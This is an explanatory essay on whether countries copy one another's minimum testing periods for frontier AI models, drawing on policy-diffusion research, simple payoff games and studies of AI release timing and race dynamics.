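# When one country sets a minimum testing period, do others follow?

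## What a minimum testing period is and how a rule spreads between countries

A minimum testing period is a rule that forbids the release of a product until someone has tested it for a stated time. Regulators are familiar with such rules, and similar ones, from medicines, vaccines and chemicals. The idea is newer for artificial intelligence, where it concerns pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model to the public or to customers. It mainly concerns the testing of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time.

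A country that adopts a minimum testing period before others do (the lead country, which can be the EU when it acts as one) may get new products later than its neighbours, and it bears the cost of tests whose results the neighbours may be able to read for free. This disadvantage shrinks if the neighbours adopt the rule too. Whether they do depends partly on what they would gain or lose and partly on how rules spread between countries. Social scientists have studied that spread for decades, but mostly for rules on tax, car emissions and bank capital, so their theories need some adjusting to fit a rule about time.

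### Four rules for one product

Suppose that a company, Larkfield, finishes training an AI model, Plover, on 1 March and would like to sell it the same day.

Under a minimum testing period of sixty days, if testing starts on 1 March, the earliest lawful release is 30 April. Ten days without a worrying result don't bring that date forward, and an alarming result on day fifty-nine doesn't push it back, because a minimum period by itself sets only how long testing lasts, not what the testers must find or how thoroughly they must look. A badly drafted rule can therefore be met by one technician making little effort for sixty days.

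A review clock binds the regulator instead. Larkfield files a notice on 1 March, and the authority has sixty days to object. If officials clear Plover on the twelfth day, Larkfield can sell it on 13 March. If they don't respond within the sixty days, Larkfield can sell it on 30 April, the same date as under the minimum testing period, even if nobody has tested it.

An access window is the time an outside evaluator, such as a government institute, has to use a model before its release. It may have a minimum length, a maximum length or neither. A window with a minimum length is close to a minimum testing period. A sixty-day maximum lets Larkfield refuse evaluators who want ninety days, and Larkfield would still comply if it gave them only two days.

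Under a pass-or-fail standard with no minimum testing period, Plover may go on sale once it has refused, for example, 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. If the test takes a weekend and Plover passes, it can be released on 4 March, but it can't be released at all while it keeps failing.

Legislators can combine these rules. The differences between them matter when counting how many countries have followed another, because a country that takes the sixty-day figure from another's minimum testing period and uses it for a review clock has copied only the number.

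### Following by law and following by companies

In legal following, another government puts the same or a similar rule into its own law. In company-led following, firms apply the lead country's rule in other countries where no law requires it. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call these the de jure and the de facto effect, and forecast both for parts of the EU's AI Act. Company-led following can encourage legal following, because a government that adopts the rule adds little to the burden on firms that already comply with it there.

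Company-led following of a rule about time can be partial. Suppose the lead country makes Larkfield test Plover for sixty days. Larkfield may delay the launch everywhere until 30 April, which is full following. Or it may start selling Plover in every other country on 1 March and send out corrections as the testers find faults. Customers in those countries would get some of the benefit of the testing, but late, and without the protection of a delayed launch.

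### Market access

A lead country with an attractive market can make its rule a condition of market access, which applies to every product sold there, wherever it comes from. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995), which disputes the belief that liberal trade invariably undermines health, safety and environmental standards, gave the classic account of how such a rule may spread. Vogel called the mechanism the California effect, after the state whose strict car-emission standards other American states came to match. An exporter that wants to sell in a large, rich, strict market has to meet that market's standard. Once it has paid for the change, it would rather make one product than two, and it wants its rivals at home to pay as well. So it presses its own government to adopt the strict standard, often alongside environmental groups.

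In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan (2002) list four conditions that make a strict rule more likely to spread to another country: the rule concerns the product itself rather than how it is made; the strict country's market is large relative to the other's; the change costs little compared with the value of access to that market; and the exporting country's main customer is markedly stricter than the exporter. They illustrate the role of cost with two trade disputes from Sebastian Princen's work. A European ban connected with leg-hold traps moved Canada, and to a lesser degree the United States, towards stricter trapping rules. But when Europe banned hormone-treated beef, the United States kept its rules and lost an important export market, because compliance would have been expensive.

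Car emission standards remain the leading example of a rule spreading between countries. By 1976 two countries, the United States and Japan, had comprehensive emission standards for new cars. According to Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, forty-six countries had them by 2000 and sixty-seven by 2009, including thirty-six developing countries. No treaty required these standards, and Saikawa, using a statistical analysis of 129 countries, attributes their spread to the wish to stay competitive in the international market. A separate study, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, also reports evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their own standards when they export cars and parts to stricter markets.

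Critics doubt how far the effect reaches beyond products like cars. Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, pointed out that buyers can't distinguish steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so foreign buyers have no reason to care and give the producer no reason to change. Peter Swire made the same point about factory pollution and the protection of forests and wetlands, and Vogel himself accepts that the effect may be largely confined to product rules. Evidence from American states is consistent with this. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what states' industries spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". This undermines the claim that California leads other states on environmental policy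 in general, but does much less to undermine the claim about cars.

A minimum testing period fits neither of Scharpf's categories well. The first country to set one can turn away an untested product, just as California could turn away cars that failed its exhaust rules. But the tested and untested versions of Plover may be the same file, and Larkfield saves nothing in manufacturing when a second country adopts the same minimum. Larkfield's only remaining reason to lobby for the rule there is that it wants its competitors to wait too.

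Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the argument worldwide. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU exports its regulations without needing international institutions or other nations' cooperation. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out five conditions, including the following four. First, the jurisdiction needs a market that is large relative to what exporters could sell elsewhere. American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, hardly noticed its rules on recyclable parts, while Japanese and Korean makers adapted. Second, it needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude those who break them. Third, it needs a preference for strict rules, because a firm that meets the stricter of two standards already meets the laxer one. Fourth, it must regulate inelastic targets,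 meaning things that cannot leave. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules on toys, whereas capital can be moved elsewhere.

The fifth condition, non-divisibility, determines whether a rule that binds imports also changes what firms do elsewhere. It is met when a firm finds it impossible or unprofitable to behave differently in different places. The obstacle can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval had no effect, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google found it hard to separate European data from the rest, or economic, because of economies of scale. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit, in an interview about her 2020 book on the subject, that the conditions are cumulative and that only the EU now meets them.

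Where firms can divide their markets cheaply, they comply with EU rules only in the EU. Bradford gives the examples of minimum wages and DVDs, whose region codes let film distributors set a different release date for each part of the world. A minimum testing period resembles the DVD case because a firm can delay its launch in one country and not in another. Larkfield would know in Brazil whatever it learned from testing for Belgium, but it could still launch in Brazil without waiting for the Belgian testing period to end. Unless a staggered launch is costly for some other reason, a minimum testing period only weakly meets the condition in Bradford's theory that markets be hard to divide.

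The main dispute over the Brussels effect is about how far market forces alone spread EU rules. Daniel Drezner argued that standards converge when the great powers agree and split into rival camps when they do not, with each power recruiting allies. Bradford replies that firms can converge on the stricter rule even when the powers disagree, regardless of what governments sign. Her reply is convincing for mergers but less so for beef. As Patrin (2021) notes in a review of Bradford's book, the EU also exports its norms through bilateral and multilateral channels, including its neighbourhood policy, so a foreign law that resembles a European one may owe more to negotiations than to exporters. Bradford accepts that these channels operate alongside the market.

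### Learning from the leader's results

The remaining routes come from research on policy diffusion. The standard statement is Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's (2006) *Introduction* to a set of studies on how liberal economic and political policies spread. It defines diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision, and it names four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

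Learning means that the lead country's experience changes what other governments believe. The simplest model is Bayesian updating, in which an observer revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that sixty days of testing catch serious faults that a quick test misses. The probability that the lead country reports such a catch within a year is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report raises the government's belief to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 87%. If the lead country keeps its test results confidential, the belief stays at 30% however well the rule works.

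This route can fail because of secrecy, but also because a good rule may leave little to see. If developers clean up their models in advance, knowing that sixty days of scrutiny await them, the testers catch nothing, and in the arithmetic above a year without a catch cuts the belief to about 10%. Simmons and colleagues add that nothing in the process guarantees a true conclusion. Officials cannot study every country, so they look at the famous successes, and governments that each copy a few leaders and ignore their own information can end up following one another. One of the studies they introduce, on cuts in public employment in rich countries, found that governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did. Even sound evidence may not be enough when a change is burdensome and its benefits are uncertain.

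It is easier to learn whether a standard is technically feasible than whether it is beneficial. Vogel and Kagan report Swire's view that this also helps strict standards spread, because once producers have met a standard in one place, nobody elsewhere can say that it is impossible or ruinous. If developers in the lead country kept releasing models after sixty days of testing, that would show within a year or two that the rule is workable, long before anyone could measure the accidents it had prevented.

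### Imitation of a respected regulator

Governments also copy a practice without much evidence because a regulator they admire or a country they consider a peer has made it look like what a responsible state does. Simmons and colleagues call this emulation. Professional communities spread it by arguing for a policy across borders while presenting themselves as disinterested experts. Shared language, history and religion also encourage it by making some foreign examples feel closer than others.

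Countries can easily copy a rule, but the copy may have little effect. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Similarly, a government with no laboratory or evaluators could adopt a sixty-day minimum testing period, and its developers would have to wait sixty days even though nobody was competent to run the tests. Prestige also does not always have much influence on what countries copy. In the same set of studies, an analysis of bilateral investment treaties found no sign that countries copied those with which they shared a region, a language or a colonial past.

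### Pressure through trade or aid

A powerful country can require a weaker one to adopt its rule in exchange for something the weaker one wants, such as a loan, a trade agreement or membership of an organisation. The EU does so openly in its agreements with countries that hope to join it. This kind of pressure is aimed at the foreign law itself, whereas a market access condition applies to products and leaves foreign governments free to set their own rules.

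Powerful countries have the most reason to pressure others into adopting a rule when the market gives those countries no reason to follow. Beth Simmons's study of financial rules, in Vogel and Kagan's edited volume, contrasts two cases. When a dominant financial centre required banks to hold more capital, other countries had an interest in matching the requirement because doing so helped them attract money. When the centre acted against money laundering, other countries had no such interest, and a lax country might even profit. Lax rules abroad harmed the financial centres, so they worked through international institutions to force a change. Testing of AI models could resemble either case, depending on whether buyers value tested models and how far the harm from untested ones crosses borders.

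Pressure becomes less effective as the target's resistance grows, because the stronger party has to offer or threaten more and then monitor whether the weaker one enforces the rule it enacted. Pressure is also hard to identify. Simmons and colleagues argue that a claim of coercion should show who applied the pressure, that this party favoured the policy, and through what channel it exerted influence. For example, they mention the finding that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want the conditions, which let them pass policies at home that they could not otherwise get through.

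### Competition for industry

Competition for investment can spread lax rules, whereas the routes described so far spread strict ones. The textbook example is American company law, which lets a firm take its charter from any state and do business in all of them. States relaxed their rules to win the chartering fees, and Delaware, which won, is now synonymous with the race to the bottom. According to Simmons and colleagues, strict rules can hold while all competitors regulate alike, because none of them loses by it. Once one loosens its rules, for whatever reason, the others fear losing investment and jobs. Believing that firms will move is enough to make them loosen their own rules, even if the firms would have stayed.

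There is less evidence for such races than their reputation suggests. Vogel and Kagan found many studies in which environmental rules had little effect on where firms located. They cite Spar and Yoffie's explanation that a downward race needs similar goods or inputs, large differences between countries, and low costs both of abandoning old plant and of operating across borders. These conditions rarely occur together. The studies cannot rule out that fear of competition kept governments from tightening rules further. Competition can also make rules stricter. In Saikawa's account, carmakers installed cleaner technology partly because rival exporters had done so, and then asked their governments to require it of everyone.

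Whether a developer can avoid a minimum testing period by moving abroad depends largely on how the rule is drafted. If the rule applies to every model sold in the country, Larkfield gains nothing by moving its researchers abroad. If it applies only to models developed in the country, Larkfield can avoid it that way, since people and computing capacity are easier to move than a nation's consumers.

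The main objection to the scheme of four mechanisms is that they overlap in practice, as Simmons and colleagues concede. When the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan, the borrower is under pressure, but it may also have come to share the Fund's ideas. Learning from a few familiar countries is hard to separate from imitating them. Market access, which the scheme does not list separately, involves both coercion and competition. The labels are still worth keeping because the mechanisms differ in which countries should follow and when: trading partners after a market access condition, countries of any kind after a visible success, and dependent countries after a threat.

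### Following, or a common shock

Suppose a widely used AI model causes a serious accident, and within two years nine governments adopt a sixty-day minimum testing period. The eight later governments may each have reacted to the accident rather than to the first government's rule, and merely taken longer to legislate. An event that moves several countries to regulate at once is called a common shock. It produces the same pattern as following does, one adoption and then a cluster, so the order of adoption alone doesn't show that the later countries followed the first.

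Simmons and colleagues therefore take independent choice as their null hypothesis, the explanation they keep unless evidence rules it out. The worldwide opening of economies in the 1980s and 1990s followed the S-shaped curve typical of spreading innovations, in which a few countries opened hesitantly and then many opened quickly. But falling transport and communication costs were making it more costly for every country to stay closed at the same time, and that alone might have led them to open. In their view, establishing diffusion requires showing that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments act.

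The first step in judging whether one country followed another is to compare the dates on which they acted. A follower acts after the leader, and depending on the route, it acts after its main customer adopts the rule or after the leader's results appear. If countries are instead reacting to a shock, their rules cluster soon after the event. Which country appears to lead can depend on whether one compares dates of decision or dates of enforcement. Japan tightened its exhaust standards soon after the United States legislated for its own in 1970, but Japan's were in force by 1978, while the United States postponed its standards until 1983.

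Copied text is stronger evidence that one country influenced another. All sixty-seven countries in Saikawa's count adopted Japanese, American or European exhaust standards. Smog might have driven each of them to act on its own, but they would not have arrived at just three sets of limits if each had drafted its own. Even so, copied text proves only where the wording came from. If a shock such as smog prompted the second country to act, as it may have, the leader influenced the content of the rule but not the decision to regulate.

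To learn why a country adopted a rule, one has to look at the reasons its officials gave. Saikawa interviewed forty-one managers, researchers, local officials and professors in China and found that firms that already had the technology lobbied the government to adopt the European standards. A minister who has already decided may publicly cite a foreign precedent to justify the decision, or hide one out of national pride, so a memorandum written before the decision is better evidence than a speech made after it.

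The strongest evidence would come from countries that had the shock but no contact with the leader. If they regulate as fast and in the same form as the leader's partners, the leader probably made no difference. European exhaust rules come close to this test. Germany and Britain, both large car exporters, proposed adopting the American standards, but France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the proposal, and Europe wrote its own milder limits. The countries had much the same air and traffic, and they divided according to their exposure to the American market. But France knew the American rules well, so the comparison can show only the effect of the market, not of learning or imitation. It is hard to find a country cut off from the leader's trade, experts and example.

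With enough countries, statistics can substitute for the missing comparison. Simmons and colleagues recommend asking whether a country adopts a policy after its own competitors have, rather than whether open economies adopt it more often. Answering that question statistically requires dozens of adoptions, so when only five or six governments have acted, the argument has to rely on dates, drafts and memoranda.

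## Why governments follow, wait or hold out

A foreign example or pressure from exporters can put a minimum testing period on a government's agenda, but the government still has to decide whether the benefits of adopting it outweigh the drawbacks. The answer depends partly on what other governments do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can show when a government is better off following. A first model needs only two countries and four numbers.

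### A game with two countries

Each country either requires sixty days of testing or doesn't. A country that tests gives both countries a safety benefit, *b*, because a model with fewer faults does less damage wherever people use it. If both countries test, each loses *d*, mostly from paying evaluators and getting new products later. A country that tests alone loses a larger amount, *c*, because its developers also lose business to rivals that don't wait. The other country gains *g*, the business its developers win in those sixty days.

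If both countries test, each gets 2*b* − *d*. If only one tests, it gets *b* − *c* and the other gets *b* + *g*. If neither tests, both get zero.

If its neighbour already tests, a government gets 2*b* − *d* by following and *b* + *g* by holding out, so it is better off following if *b* > *d* + *g*. If its neighbour doesn't test, it gets *b* − *c* by leading alone and zero by waiting, so it is better off leading if *b* > *c*. For example, if *d* is $1 billion a year, *g* is $2 billion and *c* is $5 billion, a government is better off following when *b* is above $3 billion and leading alone when *b* is above $5 billion.

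| Payoff to | *b* = 2 | *b* = 4 | *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country, if both test | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| A country that tests alone | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| A country that abstains while the other tests | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Each country, if neither tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *b* is 2, abstaining is better whatever the other country does. This is free riding, where a country gains from the other's testing without doing its own. If both governments reason this way, they end up with 0 each, though each would have had 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Going first doesn't help, since the leader loses 3 a year while its neighbour gains 4.

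When *b* is 4, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to test if the other does and not to test alone. The outcome is stable if both test or if neither does. If the two governments decide at the same time, each should test only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If one publicly moves first, the second doesn't have to guess. It sees a law in force and would get 7 by testing but only 6 by not testing, so it follows. The first government risks losing 1 to gain 7, so if nobody would test otherwise, it should go ahead even if it thinks the chance of being followed is only slightly more than one in eight.

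When *b* is 6, each country tests whatever the other does. One will probably legislate first, and the second may look like a follower even though it would have acted anyway.

Governments probably know less about *b* than about the costs, so they may disagree about which of these games they are playing. The length of the period also matters, because each extra day costs about as much as the last, while testers are likely to find the most obvious faults early. This is one reason to debate the length, as in the American dispute over 90, 30 or 14 days.

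### What a market access condition changes

Free riding is the better choice when *b* = 2, but that changes if the leader makes its rule a condition of market access. Developers in the other country that sell to the leader's market then have to test anyway. A law at home adds less to their costs, so *d* for that country falls to 0.5. The country also gains less by abstaining, because its developers can no longer use the sixty days to win customers in the leader's market, so *g* falls to 0.5 too. The benefit of 2 now exceeds the combined 1, so the second country does better by following. It gets 3.5 if it adopts the rule and 2.5 if it doesn't. The leader, whose own costs haven't changed, gets 3 instead of losing 3.

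This calculation keeps *b* at 2, but *b* is lower if the second country's developers already test for the leader's market, because much of the safety benefit then arrives before the second country's parliament votes. A domestic law would add only the testing of models that nobody exports. If that is worth 0.8, which is less than the combined 1, the government has no reason to legislate. Company-led following can therefore make a domestic law seem unnecessary, even though it can also make the law easier to pass by lowering its cost.

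Which effect is stronger depends on the second country's industry. If many of its developers sell only at home, the law might add 1.2 rather than 0.8, and the government would adopt it. The balance also depends on whether exporters delay their launches at home. A domestic law adds little if a developer delays its launch everywhere. It adds much more if the developer launches at home on the first day and tests for the foreign market in the meantime, but that developer also loses more from the law, so *d* and *g* don't fall as far.

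The leader may not mind much whether other countries pass the same law. If foreign companies' testing supplies 1.2 of the 2 that a foreign law would have brought, the leader gets 3.2 in safety benefits, including those from its own testing, and comes out ahead if leading costs less than 3.2. A market access condition also lowers *c*, because untested foreign models can't take domestic customers from the leader's companies. A rule may therefore be worth adopting even if no other parliament copies it.

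### When one country's effort lets another relax

The game so far treats the second country's testing as worth exactly as much as the first's. Environmental economists have studied what happens when it is worth less. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered a country that cuts its pollution by more than its own interest requires, perhaps in the hope of setting an example. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Every country benefits from the total cut in emissions but pays only for its own cuts. Each further tonne brings less benefit as the total cut grows, and costs a country more as its own cut grows. When one country cuts more, the last tonne that each of the others was cutting is no longer worth its cost, so they cut less.

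For each extra tonne that one country cuts, the other changes its own cut by *B″*/(*C″* − *B″*), where *B″* is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes (a negative number) and *C″* is the rate at which the marginal cost changes (a positive one). This value always lies between 0 and −1, so the second country offsets part of the extra cut but never all of it. As an invented example, suppose each country's benefit from a total cut *q* is 12*q* − *q*²/2, and its cost is half the square of its own cut. When each country acts in its own interest, both cut 4 units. If the first then cuts 6, the second's best response is to cut 3, so the total rises from 8 to 9, rather than to the 10 it would reach if the second still cut 4. The first country's net benefit falls from 56 to 49.5, while the second's rises from 56 to 63.

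According to Brandt, Hoel also found that total emissions could rise in the worst case, and concluded that "it might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to press its government to act alone.

Two countries' tests of the same model can overlap in the same way, because the second set of testers is looking for whatever the first set missed. Suppose the first country's testing is worth 4 and the second's adds only 2.5. Following has to be worth more than 3, so a government that would have followed at 4 now holds out. The overlap is smaller if the second country tests different models, or tests the same ones in other languages or for other dangers. A government that adopts another country's sixty-day minimum also can't shorten it by small degrees, although it can choose thirty days instead.

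Hoel later qualified the result with Golombek in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*. In their model, environmental policy influences the development of cleaner technology, which can spread abroad, so it is no longer obvious that cuts in some countries raise emissions in others. A country that tests first may similarly publish its methods and train evaluators whom other governments can hire. If that lowers the second country's cost of testing from 1 to 0.25, following has to be worth only 2.25, so the 2.5 in the example is enough.

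### A first move as evidence

Hoel's model assumes that countries know what pollution control costs. Real governments often don't, and they may learn something from seeing another government pay for it. Brandt changes the model to allow for this by assuming that costs are the same in every country, and that a government can pay to learn them privately but can't prove its findings to others. Announcing that costs are low would convince nobody, because a government that wants others to cut emissions would say so whether or not it was true. Cutting its own emissions is convincing if a government that knew costs were high wouldn't find it worthwhile. Under these assumptions, Brandt finds that a government benefits from acting first, and that others respond by cutting their own emissions more.

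The result depends heavily on costs being similar. If one country's costs don't indicate another's, a government would rather have its neighbours believe that its costs are high, so that they expect less from it and do more themselves. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to go first is the one with the highest estimate of how strongly others will respond, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

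A laboratory experiment supports the idea that leaders can inform their followers. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play in pairs, as leader and follower, for eighteen rounds with changing partners. In each round, players could take 40 pence for themselves or choose a joint option that paid both players the same amount. That amount was 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and only the leader learned which. If both players chose the joint option, each received twice that amount.

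When the joint option is worth 30 pence, a player who chooses it gives up 40 pence to receive 30, so neither player would choose it alone. But if both choose it, each earns 60 pence rather than 40. A follower who sees the leader choose the joint option can infer that it is worth either 30 or 60 pence. The average is 45, more than the 40 pence given up, so the follower does better to copy. A leader who foresees this should choose the joint option even when it is worth only 30.

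The students largely behaved this way. When followers could see the leader's choice, they copied it 81% of the time if the leader chose the joint option and 92% of the time if the leader refused it. When the option was worth 30 pence, leaders chose it 75% of the time if the follower could see their choice and 15% of the time if not. Total contributions were about 50% higher when the follower could see the leader's choice. Pairs also earned 91% of the highest possible amount, compared with 78% when the choice was hidden.

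In other sessions Potters and colleagues told both players the value, and the advantage of leading disappeared. Total contributions were slightly lower when the leader visibly went first, although the difference was not statistically significant. At 30 pence, followers copied a leader who chose the joint option only a third of the time, the rate at which the leader breaks even. Some followers did repay the leader's generosity, but too few to make leading worthwhile. In this experiment leaders got others to follow by giving them information they lacked.

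This suggests that a country with expert evaluators could persuade others to set a minimum testing period simply by adopting one itself, even if it kept its test results confidential. The 30-pence case also gives a leader a reason to be vague. Full publication would help convince other governments if the benefit is high, but would show them that they are better off free riding if it is middling. The comparison is limited because the students played for pence, couldn't negotiate, and knew that their leader was well informed and had the same payoffs as they did. A foreign ministry would suspect that the lead country had adopted the rule to satisfy its voters, or to favour companies that could afford the tests.

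### Could a compulsory wait make models worse?

All of this assumes that testing makes AI models safer. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that a compulsory delay makes them less safe. The paper is a preprint, labelled preliminary and not peer reviewed. In its model, two companies each build an AI system that becomes better and safer the longer they work on it, and whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market. Fear of coming second makes both release earlier than a monopolist would, and earlier than is best for society.

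The government then requires a company to wait between declaring its model finished and releasing it, and the company can't change the model during the wait. Qi concludes that companies will finish earlier by exactly the length of the wait. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Plover, would have released it in month 10 without the rule. With a one-month wait, Larkfield freezes Plover in month 9 and still releases it in month 10, so its customers get a model with nine months' work in it instead of ten. If developers behaved this way, *b* would be negative, and no government should adopt the rule, whether first or second.

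The result assumes that the developer can't repair the model during the review. Qi compares the wait to drug approval, in which a company can't reformulate its medicine while officials examine it, and accepts that the conclusion reverses without this assumption, because Larkfield would release in month 11 with eleven months' work done. Developers are able to retrain a model during testing, so the people who draft the rule have to decide whether to allow it. If every change restarts the sixty days, Larkfield will leave small faults unfixed. If changes never restart the clock, it could release a model that differs a good deal from the one the evaluators saw. A short retest of whatever has changed would limit both problems.

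Qi also assumes that testing reveals nothing, because everyone in the model already knows how good a system is after any number of months' work. But evaluators test a system because they don't know what it will do. Nine months' work followed by a month of testing could well be safer than ten months' work and no testing, provided that somebody acts on what the testers find. Qi allows that the benefit of screening out bad systems could outweigh the lost month of work. A minimum testing period doesn't stop a developer from releasing a bad system, so this argument is strongest when the rule comes with a pass-or-fail standard, or when a developer that ignored a bad result would face lawsuits.

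Qi's proof also appears to contain a mistake. Qi calculates when a company would be indifferent between being first and being second. In the appendix, the delay multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, which cancels, so the companies should still be indifferent after ten months' work. Larkfield would then freeze Plover in month 10 and release it in month 11, with the same quality as without the rule. Qi nevertheless states that the freeze would happen earlier, in month 9. That would be more plausible if Larkfield had to keep up with a rival not covered by the rule, because Larkfield would have to stop work in month 9 to match a rival's release in month 10. A country that binds only its own developers puts them in this position. A market access condition protects them at home but not in other markets.

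Qi recommends a minimum standard of quality, which in the paper's model is the same as a minimum period of development. If Qi is right, the harm comes from starting the clock when the developer freezes its model, rather than from setting a minimum time.

### Waiting for a rival, or racing it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) drops the assumption that nobody learns anything. In its model, two companies can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A release shows the whole market whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. Private testing gives only an imperfect indication of safety. Because the two systems are similar, each company can learn something about its own from the other's experience. The company that releases first gets a larger market share.

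Competition can then keep the companies from maximising their joint profit in two ways. If private testing is accurate, there is nothing to learn from an early release and both should wait, but each may release early for fear of losing the market. If private testing is inaccurate and the systems are very similar, early releases would be useful to both companies, but one or both may hold back, hoping the other will go first and find out whether the systems are safe. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the companies go from racing to waiting for each other. Eventually, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

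Choi and colleagues write about companies, but governments can wait for each other too. A country that adopts no rule can read the leader's published results and warn its own users, which makes abstaining more attractive. Suppose this raises *g* from 2 to 6, with *b* at 6 and the other numbers as before. If both countries test, each still gets 11, but a country that abstains while the other tests now gets 12. A country that tests alone gets 1, compared with 0 if neither tests. Each government would therefore test if it were sure that the other wouldn't, but each also has a reason to wait for the other to go first, so testing could be delayed for years even if both want models tested.

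Officials in the lead country can also learn by waiting. If their rule keeps Plover off the market for sixty days while people elsewhere use it, the officials find out what goes wrong there. However, Plover launches later in their own country, and foreign users take the risk.

Governments see the stakes differently when they believe that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI system will gain a lasting advantage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models such a race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. If both choose the same pace, each has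 an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to win the race. If either accelerates, both face the expected harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country which keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20, a quarter of the 80-point difference between first and second. If the shared cost, which both countries bear once either accelerates, is 15, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 25, they are in a coordination game, and each keeps to the baseline pace if it trusts the other to do the same.

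In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone. If either country accelerates, both face the full danger, so the cautious one lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger. The earlier game's result for *b* = 6, where each country tests whatever the other does, therefore can't occur. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one. That seems likely, because two hurried developers can make more mistakes than one, and a country that tests alone would then reduce the danger somewhat.

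In another version of the model, the race lasts many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because what the countries earn in the meantime then counts for more. A country can also threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once, but this works only if each can detect what the other is doing. In all versions, the countries choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice, and the report lists sequential moves as an extension still to be worked out. In the example with a shared cost of 25, if one country visibly and irreversibly committed to the baseline pace, the other would have reason to match it, since it would get 60 by matching and 55 by accelerating. With a shared cost of 15, it would get 65 by accelerating, so the commitment would fail.

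### Acting alone, matching offers and joint entry into force

A government that fears free riding can pass a law that takes effect only when a named country has an equivalent law in force. With *b* at 2, this matching offer succeeds where a first move fails, because the other country can no longer get 4 by abstaining while its neighbour tests. It gets 3 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest formal model of such an offer for AI. In the model, developers race for a prize and can either follow safety precautions, which take money and time, or ignore them and risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time they copy whichever strategy earns the most. If developers who ignore precautions work one and a half times as fast as those who follow them,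 ignoring them is best for everyone when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with precautions, but developers end up ignoring them. Above 78%, they take precautions without being told to.

Punishing all carelessness helps in the middle range, but in the lowest it discourages risks worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore let developers make a pledge that holds only if all parties agree to it, with penalties only for those who break it. If the other side refuses, a developer that would have kept the pledge can skip precautions rather than be the only one taking them. This produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risks in the lowest. It relies on someone noticing when a developer breaks the pledge.

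Governments would have the same difficulty, and they would also have to agree on what counts as matching another country's rule. A country could adopt the sixty days as a deadline for review instead of a minimum for testing, or it could require testing but assign only one technician to it. It would then appear to have kept the agreement while getting most of the benefit of its partner's work.

A treaty can settle such definitions in advance, and it can include a clause that delays its effect until a certain number of states have joined. The economist Scott Barrett has done much of the work on when environmental treaties, including those with such a clause, can hold without a world government to enforce them. Brandt reports that Barrett, in papers from 1990 and 1994, seriously questioned how effective environmental treaties are in general, because it is hard to give states a reason to do more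 than they would have done anyway.

An example with ten countries shows how the clause works. Each country that tests loses 2 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.5, so none would test alone. If the treaty starts once five have joined, each member gains 2.5 and loses 2, and none of the five wants to leave because the treaty would then collapse. The other five gain 2.5 without testing, so they have no reason to join. If the treaty needs all ten, each gains 5 and loses 2, and no country can free ride because a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing.

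A high threshold works only if states believe that the members will stick to it. Suppose a treaty needs ten ratifications, and nine countries have ratified but the tenth refuses. The nine would gain 2.5 each by amending the treaty and going ahead, and the tenth would then get 4.5 without testing, rather than 3 by joining. If it expects them to amend the treaty, it will hold out. A lower threshold makes holding out less useful but allows some free riders from the start. The dilemma is milder in a coordination game, because a country that holds out will want to join once others have started.

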